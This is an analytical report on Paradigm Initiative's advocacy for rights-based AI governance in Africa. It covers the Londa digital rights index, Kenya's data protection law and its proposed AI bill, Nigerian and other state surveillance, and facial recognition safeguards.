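# Paradigm Initiative's advocacy on AI policy and human rights in Africa

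## What Paradigm Initiative is and how it approaches AI

Paradigm Initiative is a non-profit organisation that works for digital rights in Africa, meaning people's rights to free expression, privacy and information when they use digital technology. It has its headquarters in Lagos and has worked in Nigeria since 2007 and in other African countries since 2017. It argues that governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) according to their existing human rights duties, and that the people affected should help write the rules.

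'Gbenga Sesan is the executive director of Paradigm Initiative, whose *2025 Annual Impact Report* lists a team of 22 and offices in Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Most of its work has little to do with AI. In 2025 it taught digital skills to 721 young people in 12 countries, trained about 282 judges, prosecutors and law enforcement officers, ran 11 court cases and hosted a forum with 623 delegates. AI governance became a strategic priority that year. The organisation counts 61 research publications and policy outputs under that priority, but the figure includes work on robotics, counter-terrorism and business. It also studies surveillance technology and comments on governments' AI plans, partly through its periodical, the Digital Policy Digest.

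Paradigm Initiative has little evidence that it has influenced AI policy. It described a UN human rights office report as an early indicator of influence because the report contained themes that it and other groups had raised. Many groups send the UN similar submissions, so shared themes are weak evidence that any one group influenced the report.

Paradigm Initiative gets most of its money from programme grants and institutional funding, and some from investment income on an endowment. Two American foundations publish their grants to it. The larger grant is the Ford Foundation's *General support and core support for institutional strengthening*, worth $3,015,000 from July 2024 to June 2029, or about $600,000 a year if spread evenly. The Mott Foundation's *Promoting Digital Inclusion and Rights in Africa* adds $250,000 over two years from July 2025. In the impact report, Sesan wrote of "shrinking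 funding" in 2025 and did not expect the "funding crunch" to pass quickly, but gave no figure for the loss. The report's financial overview describes types of income but gives no amounts or donors' names, so it is unclear whether the donors include technology companies, which the organisation asks governments to regulate.

### Rights-based AI governance

Rights-based AI governance means regulating AI through existing duties to protect human rights such as privacy, equality and free expression. It identifies the right at stake, the duty that follows from it, a test of whether that duty has been met, and a remedy for people who are harmed.

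The rights come first from the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a 1981 treaty. Article 9 protects expression and access to information. The Charter has no article on privacy, which is a weakness for an approach that relies on it so heavily. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors states' compliance with the Charter, addressed privacy in its 2019 Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information. Principle 40 gives everyone a right to privacy, including confidential communications and the protection of personal information. The declaration is soft law, so it guides states but doesn't bind them as a treaty does. Campaigners who need a binding duty on privacy usually turn to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights or to a national constitution.

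Once a right exists, the state must respect it and protect people from others who would violate it. The state may restrict some rights, but only by law, for a legitimate aim, and only if the restriction is necessary for that aim and goes no further than the aim requires (the test of necessity and proportionality). People whose rights the state has violated must be able to seek redress.

The steps can be applied to Egypt's 2018 cybercrime law, which requires service providers to store users' data for 180 days (Article 2). In Paradigm Initiative's *Egypt Country Report 2024* (2025), the researcher Mohamed Farahat asks parliament to add a justification for the six months. This is a question of proportionality, because the law goes too far if investigators could manage with thirty days of data or with the records of suspects alone. Egypt looks better on remedies, at least on paper, because Article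 99 of the constitution makes violating private life a crime and lets the victim bring a criminal case directly. The storage rule doesn't involve AI, but a government that wanted to use AI software to search those records for suspicious patterns would have to justify the search as well as the storage.

Egypt's National Council for Artificial Intelligence adopted a Charter for Responsible AI in 2023, with voluntary principles of fairness, transparency and accountability, while the country still had no binding law on AI. A job applicant rejected by a biased program can cite the fairness principle but cannot sue under it. Farahat adds that Egypt's cybercrime and data protection laws cannot fully regulate AI because they deal with human acts. This part of the argument seems weaker, since a person or company deploys every such system and a law on human acts can apply to them.

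Egypt's first AI strategy, from 2021, and other governments' plans treat AI mainly as a matter of economic development. Paradigm Initiative's *Londa 2025 Digital Rights and Inclusion in Africa Report* (2026) describes Egypt's second strategy, for 2025 to 2030, as more firmly grounded in human rights. But only one of its six goals is about ethics and regulation, while the rest concern applications, data, computing infrastructure, start-ups and skilled workers. A rights-based plan would also specify what a ministry must check before it buys an AI system. This is usually done through a human rights impact assessment, which examines which rights the system could harm and how to prevent that.

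Rights can be hard to enforce. Egypt's constitution forbids surveillance of communications without a reasoned court order for a specific period, but Farahat describes several other laws that give the authorities a legal basis for surveillance. A right can fail in practice, as an ethics principle can, but it gives a lawyer something to argue from in countries where courts will listen.

### The African Commission's study

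The African Commission has taken the same approach to the whole continent in its 2025 study of human and peoples' rights in relation to AI, robotics and other emerging technologies. The African Charter protects peoples as well as individuals, and one of the rights it gives a people is the right to development. Advocates can therefore ask whether a population gains anything when companies build products from its data, a question that privacy law tends to miss. Like the 2019 declaration, the study does not bind states, but advocates can cite it as an authority to a ministry or a judge.

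Paradigm Initiative says in an account of its AI work that it reviewed the draft in 2024 as part of a regional expert group. It does not name any passage that changed as a result, so readers cannot judge how much it contributed to the final text.

### "Locked Out of the AI Revolution"

Paradigm Initiative's concerns about AI extend beyond rights. *Locked Out of the AI Revolution* (Suleiman, 2021), a policy brief by Sani Suleiman, a programmes officer at the organisation, examines why Africa has so small a part in making the technology or setting its rules. The brief carries a 2021 copyright line, but it places the G7 summit in Hiroshima in "May this year", so it dates from 2023.

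Suleiman begins with the history of the internet and social media, which reached African countries with rules that others had written, and platforms' terms of service grew out of American law. Suleiman expects AI to follow the same pattern, for reasons that reinforce one another. Poor connections, scarce research money, weak government support and unequal schooling keep people out of the field. So little accurate, current data exists about Africans that imported systems may fail to recognise large parts of the population or be biased against them. Most successful African AI ventures depend on foreign partners for money and expertise. Wealthy countries also hold the important meetings. The G7, for example, launched an AI governance process at its Hiroshima summit, and Suleiman expected Africans to have little say in it.

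The brief recommends that the African Union adopt a single programme of action on AI to align national efforts and give the continent a common position abroad. It also recommends that governments police anticompetitive conduct in AI and write national AI policies. Suleiman estimates that about 35 African countries were relying on data protection law alone, and calls this insufficient. The brief also calls for infrastructure, research funding, exchange programmes and partnerships with private companies.

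Much of this could appear in a ministry's growth plan. Suleiman cites a PwC forecast that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and treats biased data largely as a problem of representation and consumer protection. The brief contains no necessity test and no remedy for people wronged by an AI system. It also relies on other people's work, with no survey or case study of its own, and the PwC figure doesn't measure what Africa in particular stands to lose. The brief is persuasive about who holds power over AI, but it sets no limits on what African governments may do with the technology.

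Some of what Suleiman wanted has since happened. The African Union published a continental AI strategy in 2024, and the Londa 2025 report counts 17 African countries with national strategies. No evidence links either development to the brief.

### Londa and its score index

Londa is Paradigm Initiative's annual country-by-country report on digital rights and inclusion. The name is Zulu for protect or defend. The 2025 edition covers 29 countries. Researchers combine documents with other evidence, then score each government from 1 (wholly non-compliant) to 5 (fully compliant) on 12 indicators that the organisation drew from the African Commission's 2019 declaration. The scores are added to give a total out of 60. The lowest possible total is 12, so poor scores look slightly better than they are. Sudan's 20, for example, is only a sixth of the way from the minimum to the maximum.

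African digital rights researchers write the chapters, and they know the local laws and languages in a way that a distant ranking body may not. Some are not independent of Paradigm Initiative, whose staff wrote or co-wrote the chapters on Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The chapters on Angola, Ethiopia, Sudan, Tanzania and Tunisia are anonymous, which is understandable where critics face arrest, but readers cannot check who wrote them. There are also editing mistakes, such as in the French edition, where the reason given for Ethiopia's digital inclusion score repeats word for word the one given for children's online safety.

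One indicator deals with AI and another with surveillance, and both are narrow. The AI indicator covers national strategies for AI and emerging technologies, but not whether a government's systems have harmed anyone. The surveillance indicator covers invasion of the privacy of communications, so facial recognition in the street is a borderline case. Neither indicator carries extra weight, so a country can lose at most four points for spying on its citizens, and it can gain four by going from the lowest score to the highest on AI strategy.

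Egypt is a good test of what this does to the ranking. In 2021 the African Digital Rights Network, a group of researchers, put Egypt among the countries where privacy was least protected. Four years later it ranks fifth in Londa, behind South Africa, Ghana, Namibia and Senegal, as reported by Okonji (2026), in *Nigeria Drops in Africa’s Digital Rights Score Index as South Africa Leads*. A difference between experts does not explain the gap, because Farahat wrote both the Egypt chapter of the 2021 review and the Egypt chapter of Londa 2025. These are the scores that changed, together with the two for AI and surveillance:

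| Indicator for Egypt | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy of communications | 1 | 1 |
| AI and emerging technology strategies | 5 | 5 |
| Arbitrary arrests and harassment | 1 | 3 |
| Data protection law | 3 | 4 |
| Disclosure of information | 3 | 5 |
| Measures for internet access | 4 | 5 |
| Children's online safety | 3 | 4 |
| Digital inclusion | 4 | 5 |

Londa agrees with the 2021 review on surveillance and gives Egypt a 1, the lowest possible score. In 2025 Egypt passed a new code of criminal procedure that, according to Farahat, strengthens surveillance and lacks precise time limits for it, but the score could not fall any further to reflect this. An open data policy helped raise Egypt's disclosure score by two points. Its data protection score also rose, although Egypt had still not set up the authority that would enforce the data protection law.

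The arrests score is the hardest to accept. Farahat justifies raising it from 1 to 3 by saying that there were no arbitrary arrests in 2025 and that the authorities released prisoners such as the activist Alaa Abdel Fattah. Human Rights Watch (2026) says that in the same year Egypt systematically dismantled basic freedoms and kept rights defenders, journalists and activists in prison. Freedom House reports enforced disappearances and torture of online activists and journalists, though the example it dates, the cartoonist Ashraf Omar, is from July 2024. People in prison in 2025 may have been arrested years earlier, so neither account strictly disproves the claim about new arrests. But the indicator also covers harassment, and the increase looks generous given this record.

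Even the total is uncertain. The French edition prints 40, its rows appear to add up to 39, and Global Voices' *The signal we cannot ignore* (2026) gives 38, up from 32 in 2024. Only 38 fits fifth place, because Senegal ranks fourth with 38. Kenya is seventh with 37 and Nigeria tenth with 35, so the seven countries from fourth to tenth are within three points of one another, and one generous judgement can move a country several places. There are also few earlier rankings to compare with, because the index was new in the 2024 edition, as the Press Council of South Africa's *Digital rights, inclusion conference highlights human rights elements* (2025) noted. Egypt was then outside the top ten.

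Kenya's score rose for the same reason. Tech-ish's *Kenya’s Digital Rights Score Went Up in 2025* attributes the increase from 34 to 37 to a new AI strategy, child protection guidelines and favourable court rulings. That same year, a blogger died in police custody after being arrested over a social media post. An index that rewards laws and strategies tends to favour governments that write good rules, even if they ignore them. However, Londa prints a reason beside each score, so readers can see that Egypt, which ranked fifth, scored 1 for privacy.

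## Data protection law as a check on algorithmic harm

Few African countries have a law on AI, so people harmed by an automated system often have to rely on data protection law, which limits what companies and public bodies may do with personal information. Paradigm Initiative has examined how well this works in Kenya, where the Data Protection Act 2019 set up the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner.

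### The 2022 brief on AI in Kenya

*Artificial Intelligence in Kenya*, a policy brief for Paradigm Initiative (Akello, 2022), describes AI tools that Kenyans use in agriculture, finance, health and education. Farmers photograph their crops and the Eska app checks them for disease, medical staff use Tambua Health to analyse the sounds of a patient's heart and lungs, and Angaza Elimu adapts lessons to each pupil. Lending apps matter most for data protection. They require no collateral, so they can serve people without bank accounts, but they assess borrowers using data from their phones, including contacts, text messages, photographs and installed apps.

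Akello names many harms: lost jobs, biased decisions, surveillance, worse results for women, political manipulation, misuse of personal data and the wrongful removal of online posts. Some of the evidence comes from Kenya. Before the 2017 election, for example, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica targeted voters with frightening messages about the opposition candidate Raila Odinga, and hate speech stayed online after people reported it.

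Akello explains algorithmic bias with American and international reports rather than Kenyan evidence. The brief claims that lending apps give women unfair credit scores because women have less internet access and so less browsing history. This claim rests largely on an Africa-wide study by the civic technology group Pollicy. The brief cites no case of a Kenyan woman refused a loan for this reason, and no lender's approval rates for men and women. Kenyan lenders use methods that could discriminate, but the brief doesn't establish that they do.

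Akello asks the government for a regulatory framework that protects rights, as the government's own task force recommended in 2019, and for an end to AI surveillance. Akello also asks developers to use data "free of bias", which is hardly possible. A duty to test systems for unequal results would be easier to meet and to enforce. The brief is also surprisingly lenient on data protection. Drawing on a think tank attached to a business law firm, Akello wants regulators to apply the limits on collecting and reusing data "reasonably" so that AI can advance, but those limits would stop a lending app from copying a borrower's photographs.

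### Whether the Data Protection Act is enough

On 30 January 2024 Paradigm Initiative held a town hall meeting in Nairobi on whether the Act was ready for AI. Matimbe, Wanjiru and Ndlovu (2024), in *Digital Policy Digest*, reported that participants thought it did too little about automated decision-making, in which a computer makes decisions about people with little or no human judgement. They wanted new legislation, common rules across the region so that technology companies could not avoid regulation, and public education through TikTok videos and comic strips. The article doesn't name the participants or give their number, so their agreement is weak evidence about the law.

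Matimbe and colleagues also compared the Act with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, a non-binding international standard from 2021. They credited the Act with requiring fair processing, prohibiting discrimination, making organisations open about their use of data and promoting awareness of data rights. They found that it did not deal adequately with bias in algorithms or require anyone to explain how an algorithm works. It also had no provisions for ethical impact assessments of AI, AI literacy or the involvement of different groups in AI governance, and it did not address energy use.

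The criticism of the Act on automated decisions is too strong. The Digest article never discusses section 35 of the official text, Kenya Law's *Data Protection Act*, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them significantly. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person has consented.

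An organisation that makes a decision about a person by computer alone must also notify them in writing. The person can then ask it to reconsider or to take a new decision that does not rely solely on a computer. The three exceptions remove the right to avoid an automated decision, but on a plain reading they leave these duties in place.

The *Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022) fill two of the gaps that Matimbe and colleagues identified. Regulation 22 requires organisations to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to process data in a way that eliminates bias and discriminatory effects. The regulations had been in force for two years when the town hall met, and the article lists them among the Act's achievements without describing what they require. Section 31 of the Act also requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing, which must cover necessity,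 proportionality and risks to people's rights. This assessment partly substitutes for a human rights impact assessment, although it focuses on personal data.

The Act has a different weakness in the word "solely". Regulation 22 covers only decisions made "without any human involvement". A lender could therefore have an employee click "confirm" on each refusal and argue that the rules on automated decisions do not apply.

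### A loan refused by an algorithm

Suppose that a market trader in Nairobi applies for a small loan through an app. The app reads her phone, gives her a low score and refuses her within seconds. If no human took part, she can demand the following:

| What the trader can demand | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Written notice that a computer alone made the decision | As soon as reasonably practicable |
| A free copy of her personal data | 7 days |
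| Correction of inaccurate data | 14 days |
| Reconsideration, or a new decision not made solely by computer | A reasonable period |
| An investigation of her complaint by the Data Commissioner | 90 days |

She should ask for a new decision rather than a reconsideration, because the lender could reconsider by running the same program again. She can also demand information about how the scoring works and put her case to a human. If the lender says she consented, she can reply that, under the regulations, consent isn't free when the lender makes it a non-negotiable part of its terms. The lender would do better to argue that automated scoring is necessary for the contract, since checking thousands of tiny loans by hand would cost more than the loans earn. That argument might defeat her objection to the automated decision, but she would keep her right to ask for a new decision.

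The Act does not entitle her to the loan, and a human may refuse her again for the same reasons. It also does not clearly entitle her to the formula behind her score, since "meaningful information" could be a general statement that the app considers income and repayment history. The largest gap is in proving discrimination. She can obtain her own data but not other applicants', so she cannot find out whether the app refuses women more often than men with similar incomes. The Data Commissioner can demand other applicants' records, but someone in the office would have to think to ask for them and know how to analyse them.

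The penalties are also small. In a single penalty, the Commissioner can fine a company up to five million shillings or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower, so a lender with a turnover of 100 million shillings would pay at most one million. The trader can also claim compensation under section 65, including for distress, if she can show that the lender broke the Act and that this caused her damage.

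She would find it harder to challenge the state. The Act exempts processing that is necessary for national security or "public interest", though such processing must still follow basic principles such as lawfulness and collecting no more data than necessary. A ministry that used an algorithm to refuse her a benefit could try to rely on that exemption.

### A separate AI regulator

Matimbe and colleagues concluded that Kenya should set up an independent office for AI, separate from the data protection authority, mainly because AI raises questions beyond personal data, such as copyright. If a crop app misreads a photograph and a farmer loses a harvest, for example, the Data Commissioner has little to investigate, because a picture of a diseased leaf is not usually personal data.

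In February 2026 Senator Karen Nyamu introduced a bill to create such an office. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), an AI Commissioner would sort systems into four levels of risk, investigate complaints and keep a public register of high-risk systems. Anyone using a high-risk system, such as one in finance or health care, would first have to assess its effects on human rights. People who skipped the required risk assessment could face a fine of five million shillings, two years in prison or both. The bill is close to what Paradigm Initiative had wanted, but no evidence shows that the organization influenced it. The Open Government Partnership lists Paradigm Initiative among about a dozen civil society groups supporting a Kenyan government commitment on automated decision-making and related subjects, which suggests access to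 officials but not necessarily influence over them.

The main objections to a new office are overlapping powers and cost. Latif (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, welcomes an independent commissioner but points out that the central bank and the communications, insurance and capital markets regulators already oversee AI in their own sectors to some degree. The bill would let the commissioner delegate powers to them but has no procedure for settling disputes. The market trader might have to choose between the Data Commissioner, the AI Commissioner and the central bank. The law firm Oraro raised the same problem in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* and asked for a clear division of roles.

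Latif also considers the funding inadequate. The office would have to audit systems across the economy using parliamentary allocations and donations, which are also the data protection authority's main sources of money. In TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026), critics warn that start-ups may not be able to afford the audits and paperwork. According to Latif, South Korea has avoided some of these problems by passing an AI law that gives its science ministry the lead instead of creating a separate regulator.

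Better drafting could fix the overlap, but two regulators would still need funding. A new office might also be less independent than its supporters hope. Latif says the bill gives it "genuine insulation from political interference", yet the president could remove the commissioner for incompetence on a minister's recommendation. Until parliament is willing to fund a second office, it would probably do more for people like the trader by giving the Data Commissioner technical staff and closing the loophole for token human involvement.

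Kenya has moved in that direction, though not by design. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that a Senate committee rejected the bill in October 2026 because its members feared that harsh penalties and compliance rules would hold back local innovation. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and wait for a national AI policy. The government had already unveiled a national AI strategy in March 2025, according to EY (2025).

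Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner has drafted a *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that applies the existing Act to AI systems from design to deletion. The draft would require impact assessments for uses including loan scoring and facial recognition, according to PPC Land's *Kenya forces impact assessments on recommendation engines and 7 other AI uses*. If the Office adopts it, the trader's lender would have to examine the risks of its scoring system before using it.

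In 2025 the High Court enforced the requirement for impact assessments when it ruled against Worldcoin, a digital identity and cryptocurrency project that had scanned the irises of hundreds of thousands of Kenyans without first carrying out an assessment. The case concerned the collection of biometric data, not an algorithmic decision, but the same duty applies to both when the risk is high. Kambua's *CIPESA Weighs in on Kenya’s Draft Guidance Notes on AI* describes the ruling and the comments that CIPESA, a digital policy organisation based in Uganda, sent to the authority. CIPESA wants human reviewers of credit decisions to have real authority to overturn them, which would address the problem of employees who only click "confirm". It also warns that oversight will remain incomplete if it leaves out government and security agencies.

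### The seven-country study

Paradigm Initiative has also compared Kenya's laws with those of Mauritius, Rwanda, South Sudan, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia. Four law firms did the research through TrustLaw, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's network for free legal work. The organisation launched the study in Kampala in November 2024, although its website dates the study 2025.

According to TechTrendsKE's *New Report Calls for Ethical AI Governance and Inclusive Laws*, the lawyers found that only Mauritius had rules written specifically for AI. The 2021 rules cover financial advice by robots and AI programs, so they would not help someone an algorithm had rejected for a job or misidentified to the police. The other countries, except South Sudan, relied on general laws, such as data protection acts, or on non-binding policies. The study recommends measuring national laws against standards such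 as UNESCO's and giving the public clear ways to take part in lawmaking.

The lawyers single out Rwanda and Uganda for progress on ethics and human rights, and present Rwanda's national AI policy and Uganda's data protection law as good examples of putting human rights first, according to TechTrendsKE. This is hard to reconcile with the organisation's other work. A few months earlier, Matimbe and colleagues had found that a data protection act was not enough in Kenya. Akello had also named Uganda as a country whose government used camera systems against its political opponents.

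The praise also conflicts with the study's own findings on participation. Most of the seven constitutions recognise a need for public participation, but governments lack clear guidelines for it and often consult only experts and well-known organisations. Information about who took part was especially scarce in Rwanda, Uganda, South Sudan and Zambia. Two countries praised as models of a rights-based approach therefore did poorly on one of its main requirements, that the people affected should help write the rules.

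Law firms are well placed to compare legal texts, and such comparisons help find gaps, but they cannot show how many complaints a regulator receives, how often it investigates an algorithm or whether anyone gets compensation. The text of the Kenyan Act looks fairly strong, for instance, but whether it helps a rejected borrower depends on whether the Data Commissioner can examine a lender's software. The *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026), from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes governments across East Africa as still considering how their existing laws apply to AI.

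### Enforcement in Nigeria

Nigeria passed its Data Protection Act in 2023. *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, a study by legal scholars at two British universities, describes enforcement across Africa as inconsistent and attributes this to limited capacity, fragmented regulation and low public awareness.

These weaknesses would matter more in a case about an algorithm than in an ordinary privacy complaint, because algorithmic discrimination is much harder to establish. Someone who receives an unwanted marketing message can show it to a judge, but a rejected borrower would need the lender's records on thousands of other people to prove discrimination.

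## Facial recognition and state surveillance

People may never find out that a police camera has scanned their faces, and the data protection laws of Kenya, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda all make exceptions for national security. *The State of Deployment of Surveillance Technologies in Africa*, written for Paradigm Initiative by Laibuta, Hove and colleagues (2024), describes how governments in 15 countries monitor people and who sells the equipment.

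The report came out in May 2024 with support from the Open Society Foundations. Its four authors each covered one region. Aishat Salami wrote on the Central African Republic, Gabon and the Republic of Congo, and Mugambi Laibuta on Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. Kuda Hove covered Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Malawi, South Africa and Zimbabwe, and Ridwan Oloyede covered Ghana, Nigeria and Senegal. They identified surveillance technologies, the agencies and companies behind them and the relevant laws, and included case studies. Laibuta describes his method as desk research, and the other chapters also draw mainly on news stories, statutes and other organisations' investigations. Most of the report concerns phones and the internet, with much less on facial recognition.

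### How cameras identify a person in a crowd

To identify people in video, facial recognition software converts each face into a set of numbers that describes its features. It compares those numbers with ones computed from photographs in a database, such as a police watchlist or a national identity register, and scores the similarity of each pair. If a score passes a threshold that the operator has chosen, the system reports a match. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people the police are looking for, but it also wrongly flags more people.

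When police scan a crowd with facial recognition, even a low error rate can make most alerts wrong. Suppose they are looking for five people among 20,000 demonstrators, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a thousand. Even if it finds all five, it will also flag about 20 others, so four alerts in five will be wrong. The task is easier at an airport gate, where the software may only need to compare a traveller with the photograph in her own passport.

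A national biometric register can help police put a name to almost any adult caught on camera, while a watchlist covers only suspects. If the register also links to SIM cards, a match gives the police a phone number, and the phone company's records show where that phone has been and whom its owner called. In Nigeria, Laibuta and colleagues found both camera networks and large biometric databases, but they document no case in which the police matched street video against the identity register.

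A government can track people's movements without face matching. In May 2020 Joana Mamombe, an opposition member of parliament in Zimbabwe, and two other activists said that state agents had abducted and tortured them. The authorities disputed this and charged the three with publishing falsehoods. A state-controlled newspaper printed a chart of their movements based on phone location data, and state television broadcast a 15-minute film with footage of them from cameras in several public places. Someone normally has to search for such clips by hand, but face-matching software could find them in minutes for anyone in the register.

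### Nigeria's SIM cards and identity numbers

In 2010 Nigeria's telecommunications regulator ordered phone companies to register every SIM card with its owner's biometric data. In 2021 the communications minister ordered that those registrations be linked to national identity numbers. The minister also gave security agencies access to the identity and SIM databases, with the president's approval. Civil society groups filed a freedom of information request to learn which law allowed this and what safeguards applied, but according to Laibuta and colleagues, the minister did not reply.

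The linkage is hard to justify as necessary and proportionate. Fighting terrorism and kidnapping is clearly a legitimate aim, but the linkage's contribution to it is doubtful. Oloyede cites 2016 research that found no evidence that compulsory SIM registration improves security, but that research predates the linkage by five years, so it can't settle whether the linkage helps.

The stronger objection is that the minister opened up everyone's records when the police had the less intrusive option of asking a judge for one suspect's. The linkage also adds to a large stock of personal data, since at least 13 Nigerian government agencies require people to register their biometrics.

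### The Eagle Eye ruling

Nigeria's anti-corruption agency, the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, launched an app called Eagle Eye in 2021. Users could photograph suspected proceeds of financial crime and send the pictures to the agency. The app had no privacy notice, and it contained advertising trackers, code that records what users do and passes the information to other companies. Ikigai Innovation Initiative, a Nigerian civil society group, complained to the body then acting as the data protection authority. It got no response and went to court.

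Ikigai showed the court how the trackers worked and which companies received the data. It argued that the app encouraged strangers to photograph people and their property. The agency replied that it did not collect personal data such as names or email addresses. The court agreed and held that the app's benefit to society outweighed the privacy concerns. An appeal was pending when Laibuta and colleagues published their report.

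The report calls the verdict disturbing, and by its account the court's reasoning looks poor. A profile of someone's online behaviour can identify them without a name. The court also seems to have weighed the app as a whole instead of asking whether its advertising trackers help to catch fraudsters. They don't, so the agency could have removed them without losing anything. But the report relies entirely on Ikigai, the losing side, for its account of the case. The case had nothing to do with facial recognition, but a judge who does not regard a behavioural profile as personal data may not be much help to someone challenging a face-matching system.

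Other African courts have been bolder. In 2021 Ghana's High Court ordered the telecoms regulator to stop collecting phone subscribers' personal information and gave the government 14 days to delete what it already had. A Kenyan court halted a digital identity scheme the same year because the government had not assessed its effect on data protection.

### How good the evidence is

Oloyede's evidence of facial recognition in West Africa is thin. It rests largely on an airport terminal with facial recognition that opened in May 2023 in Akwa Ibom, a state in southern Nigeria, and on the 2019 AI Global Surveillance Index from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The index lists Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Nigeria as users of AI surveillance tools in general. Neither source shows whom the systems scanned, how often they were wrong or whether a match led to an arrest. The chapter also mentions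 a $410 million project in Ghana that uses face-matching technology from the Chinese company Huawei, but gives no evidence about its results.

Two figures for Nigeria are wrong or misleading. Laibuta and colleagues state that the government budgeted $9 billion for surveillance in 2020, which is almost certainly a currency error. Global Voices' *COVID-19, digital rights and Nigeria's emerging surveillance state* (2021), which draws on an earlier Paradigm Initiative report, gives 9 billion naira, or $22.8 million. The table compares the naira figure with total security spending, from BudgIT's *2020 Approved Security Budget Analysis* (2020), and with the proposed federal budget, from the Centre for Social Justice's *The Review of the 2020 Federal Appropriation Bill and Estimates* (2022). It uses the budget's own rate of 305 naira to the dollar, so its first dollar amount is higher than the one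 Global Voices gives.

| Nigeria, 2020 | Naira | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 9 billion | 30 million |
| All security spending | 1.78 trillion | 5.8 billion |
| Proposed federal budget | 10.33 trillion | 33.9 billion |

Surveillance spending of $9 billion would have exceeded the entire security budget and taken more than a quarter of the federal budget.

The report also lists Nigeria among five African countries that "spend more than $1 billion every year" on surveillance technology, which most readers would take to mean $1 billion each. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023), which announced the study Oloyede cites, says the five spend at least that much combined. The British institute put Nigeria's known contracts at $2.7 billion or more over a decade, or roughly $270 million a year. That is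 still a great deal of money, but the mistakes give officials an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the report.

### The security argument

Governments say they need these systems to fight terrorism, kidnapping and ordinary crime. The threats are serious in West Africa, where the regional bloc ECOWAS counted more than 1,800 terrorist attacks in roughly the first half of 2023. A camera that recognises a known bomber at a bus station could save lives, and few groups that criticise surveillance object to watching a particular suspect with a judge's approval.

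The best-known claim of success comes from Huawei, which helped to build Kenya's camera system. In a 2016 report, the company wrote that crime had fallen by 46% in 2015 in the areas the system covered, citing the Kenyan police's annual report. Huawei sells such systems, so it had an incentive to present them well. The figure covers a single year and includes no comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, so it can't show that the cameras caused the fall.

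Laibuta and colleagues argue that surveillance has done little for security, since Nigeria remains unsafe after years of spending on it. This isn't conclusive, because crime might have been worse without the cameras. Their evidence that some equipment doesn't work is stronger. Johannesburg reported that only about half of its cameras were operating. In Abuja, where Nigeria had paid for cameras as early as 2008, the minister responsible for the capital complained in 2024 that the police and the security service had no tracking tools.

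Under the necessity test, a government that wants to limit a right must show that the measure works, so the lack of good studies counts against facial recognition cameras.

### Safeguards, not a ban

The report's most detailed recommendations are for West Africa. Under them, governments would publish their surveillance budgets and an annual account of the tools they use, the number of authorisations and any abuses. Lawmakers would replace scattered provisions with one surveillance law, require that people be told when the state has monitored them, and specify which agencies may import the technology and for what purposes. Every tool would need a human rights impact assessment before use. An independent body would review the tools and could suspend any that violated rights until the government fixed the problem.

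The report recommends that suppliers explain what their products can do and not sell them to governments that have a record of human rights violations or lack clear oversight. Based on the report's evidence, this would exclude most of the 15 governments. It would be close to an export ban if companies complied, but the recommendation is voluntary.

The West African recommendations do not include a ban on facial recognition or a moratorium on its use until safeguards exist. Paradigm Initiative has not been consistent about this, since Akello called for an end to AI surveillance in a 2022 brief on Kenya. The Institute of Development Studies also went further in 2023, when it called for abolishing surveillance technologies that violate rights.

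Safeguards are easier for governments to accept and leave room for legitimate police work. But Hove writes that southern African governments lack the political will to limit their own surveillance and that the region's courts lack independence. Safeguards that depend on those governments and courts are likely to fail where people need them most. A moratorium would be the better demand for live face matching in public places, because it would require governments to act first. Governments could also ignore a moratorium, but that would be easier to detect.

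### Resolution 573

Paradigm Initiative bases part of its case on Resolution 573, which the African Commission adopted at a session in Arusha, Tanzania, in October and November 2023. According to CIPESA's *Africa Commission Resolution A Boon For Fight Against Unlawful Surveillance* (2024), the resolution expresses concern that states are acquiring communication surveillance technologies without adequate regulation. Matimbe and colleagues list its five demands. States should:

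- keep any restriction on privacy and other freedoms necessary and proportionate;
- consider safeguards such as prior approval by an independent judge and regular independent review;
- monitor only particular targets, under a law and on reasonable suspicion of a serious crime;
- encourage privacy-protecting technology and not weaken encryption without justification;
- give victims of arbitrary surveillance a remedy and prosecute illegal surveillance.

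The resolution does not forbid all surveillance. In *Centre for Human Rights welcomes African Commission's Resolution*, the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights accepted that states may have a legitimate interest in monitoring particular people to deal with organised crime or threats to national security.

The requirement of reasonable suspicion would rule out most live facial recognition if it applied to cameras, since the software has to scan everyone to find one suspect. But the five demands concern communications, and neither they nor Londa's surveillance indicator mention cameras or face matching. An advocate would have to argue by analogy or rely on the broader right to privacy in the Commission's 2019 declaration. Matimbe and colleagues maintain that states cannot evade that declaration, because the Commission uses it to judge whether they comply with Article 9 of the African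 Charter. This argument is weaker for privacy, which the Charter does not mention.

Media Rights Agenda's *African Countries Using Digital Technologies to Repress Journalists, Others, Says ACHPR Committee* describes a call for papers in which the Commission's anti-torture committee discusses facial recognition in public spaces. The call imposes no duties, but it could lead to a text that explicitly covers cameras.

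### Biometric identity and smart cities, 2025–2026

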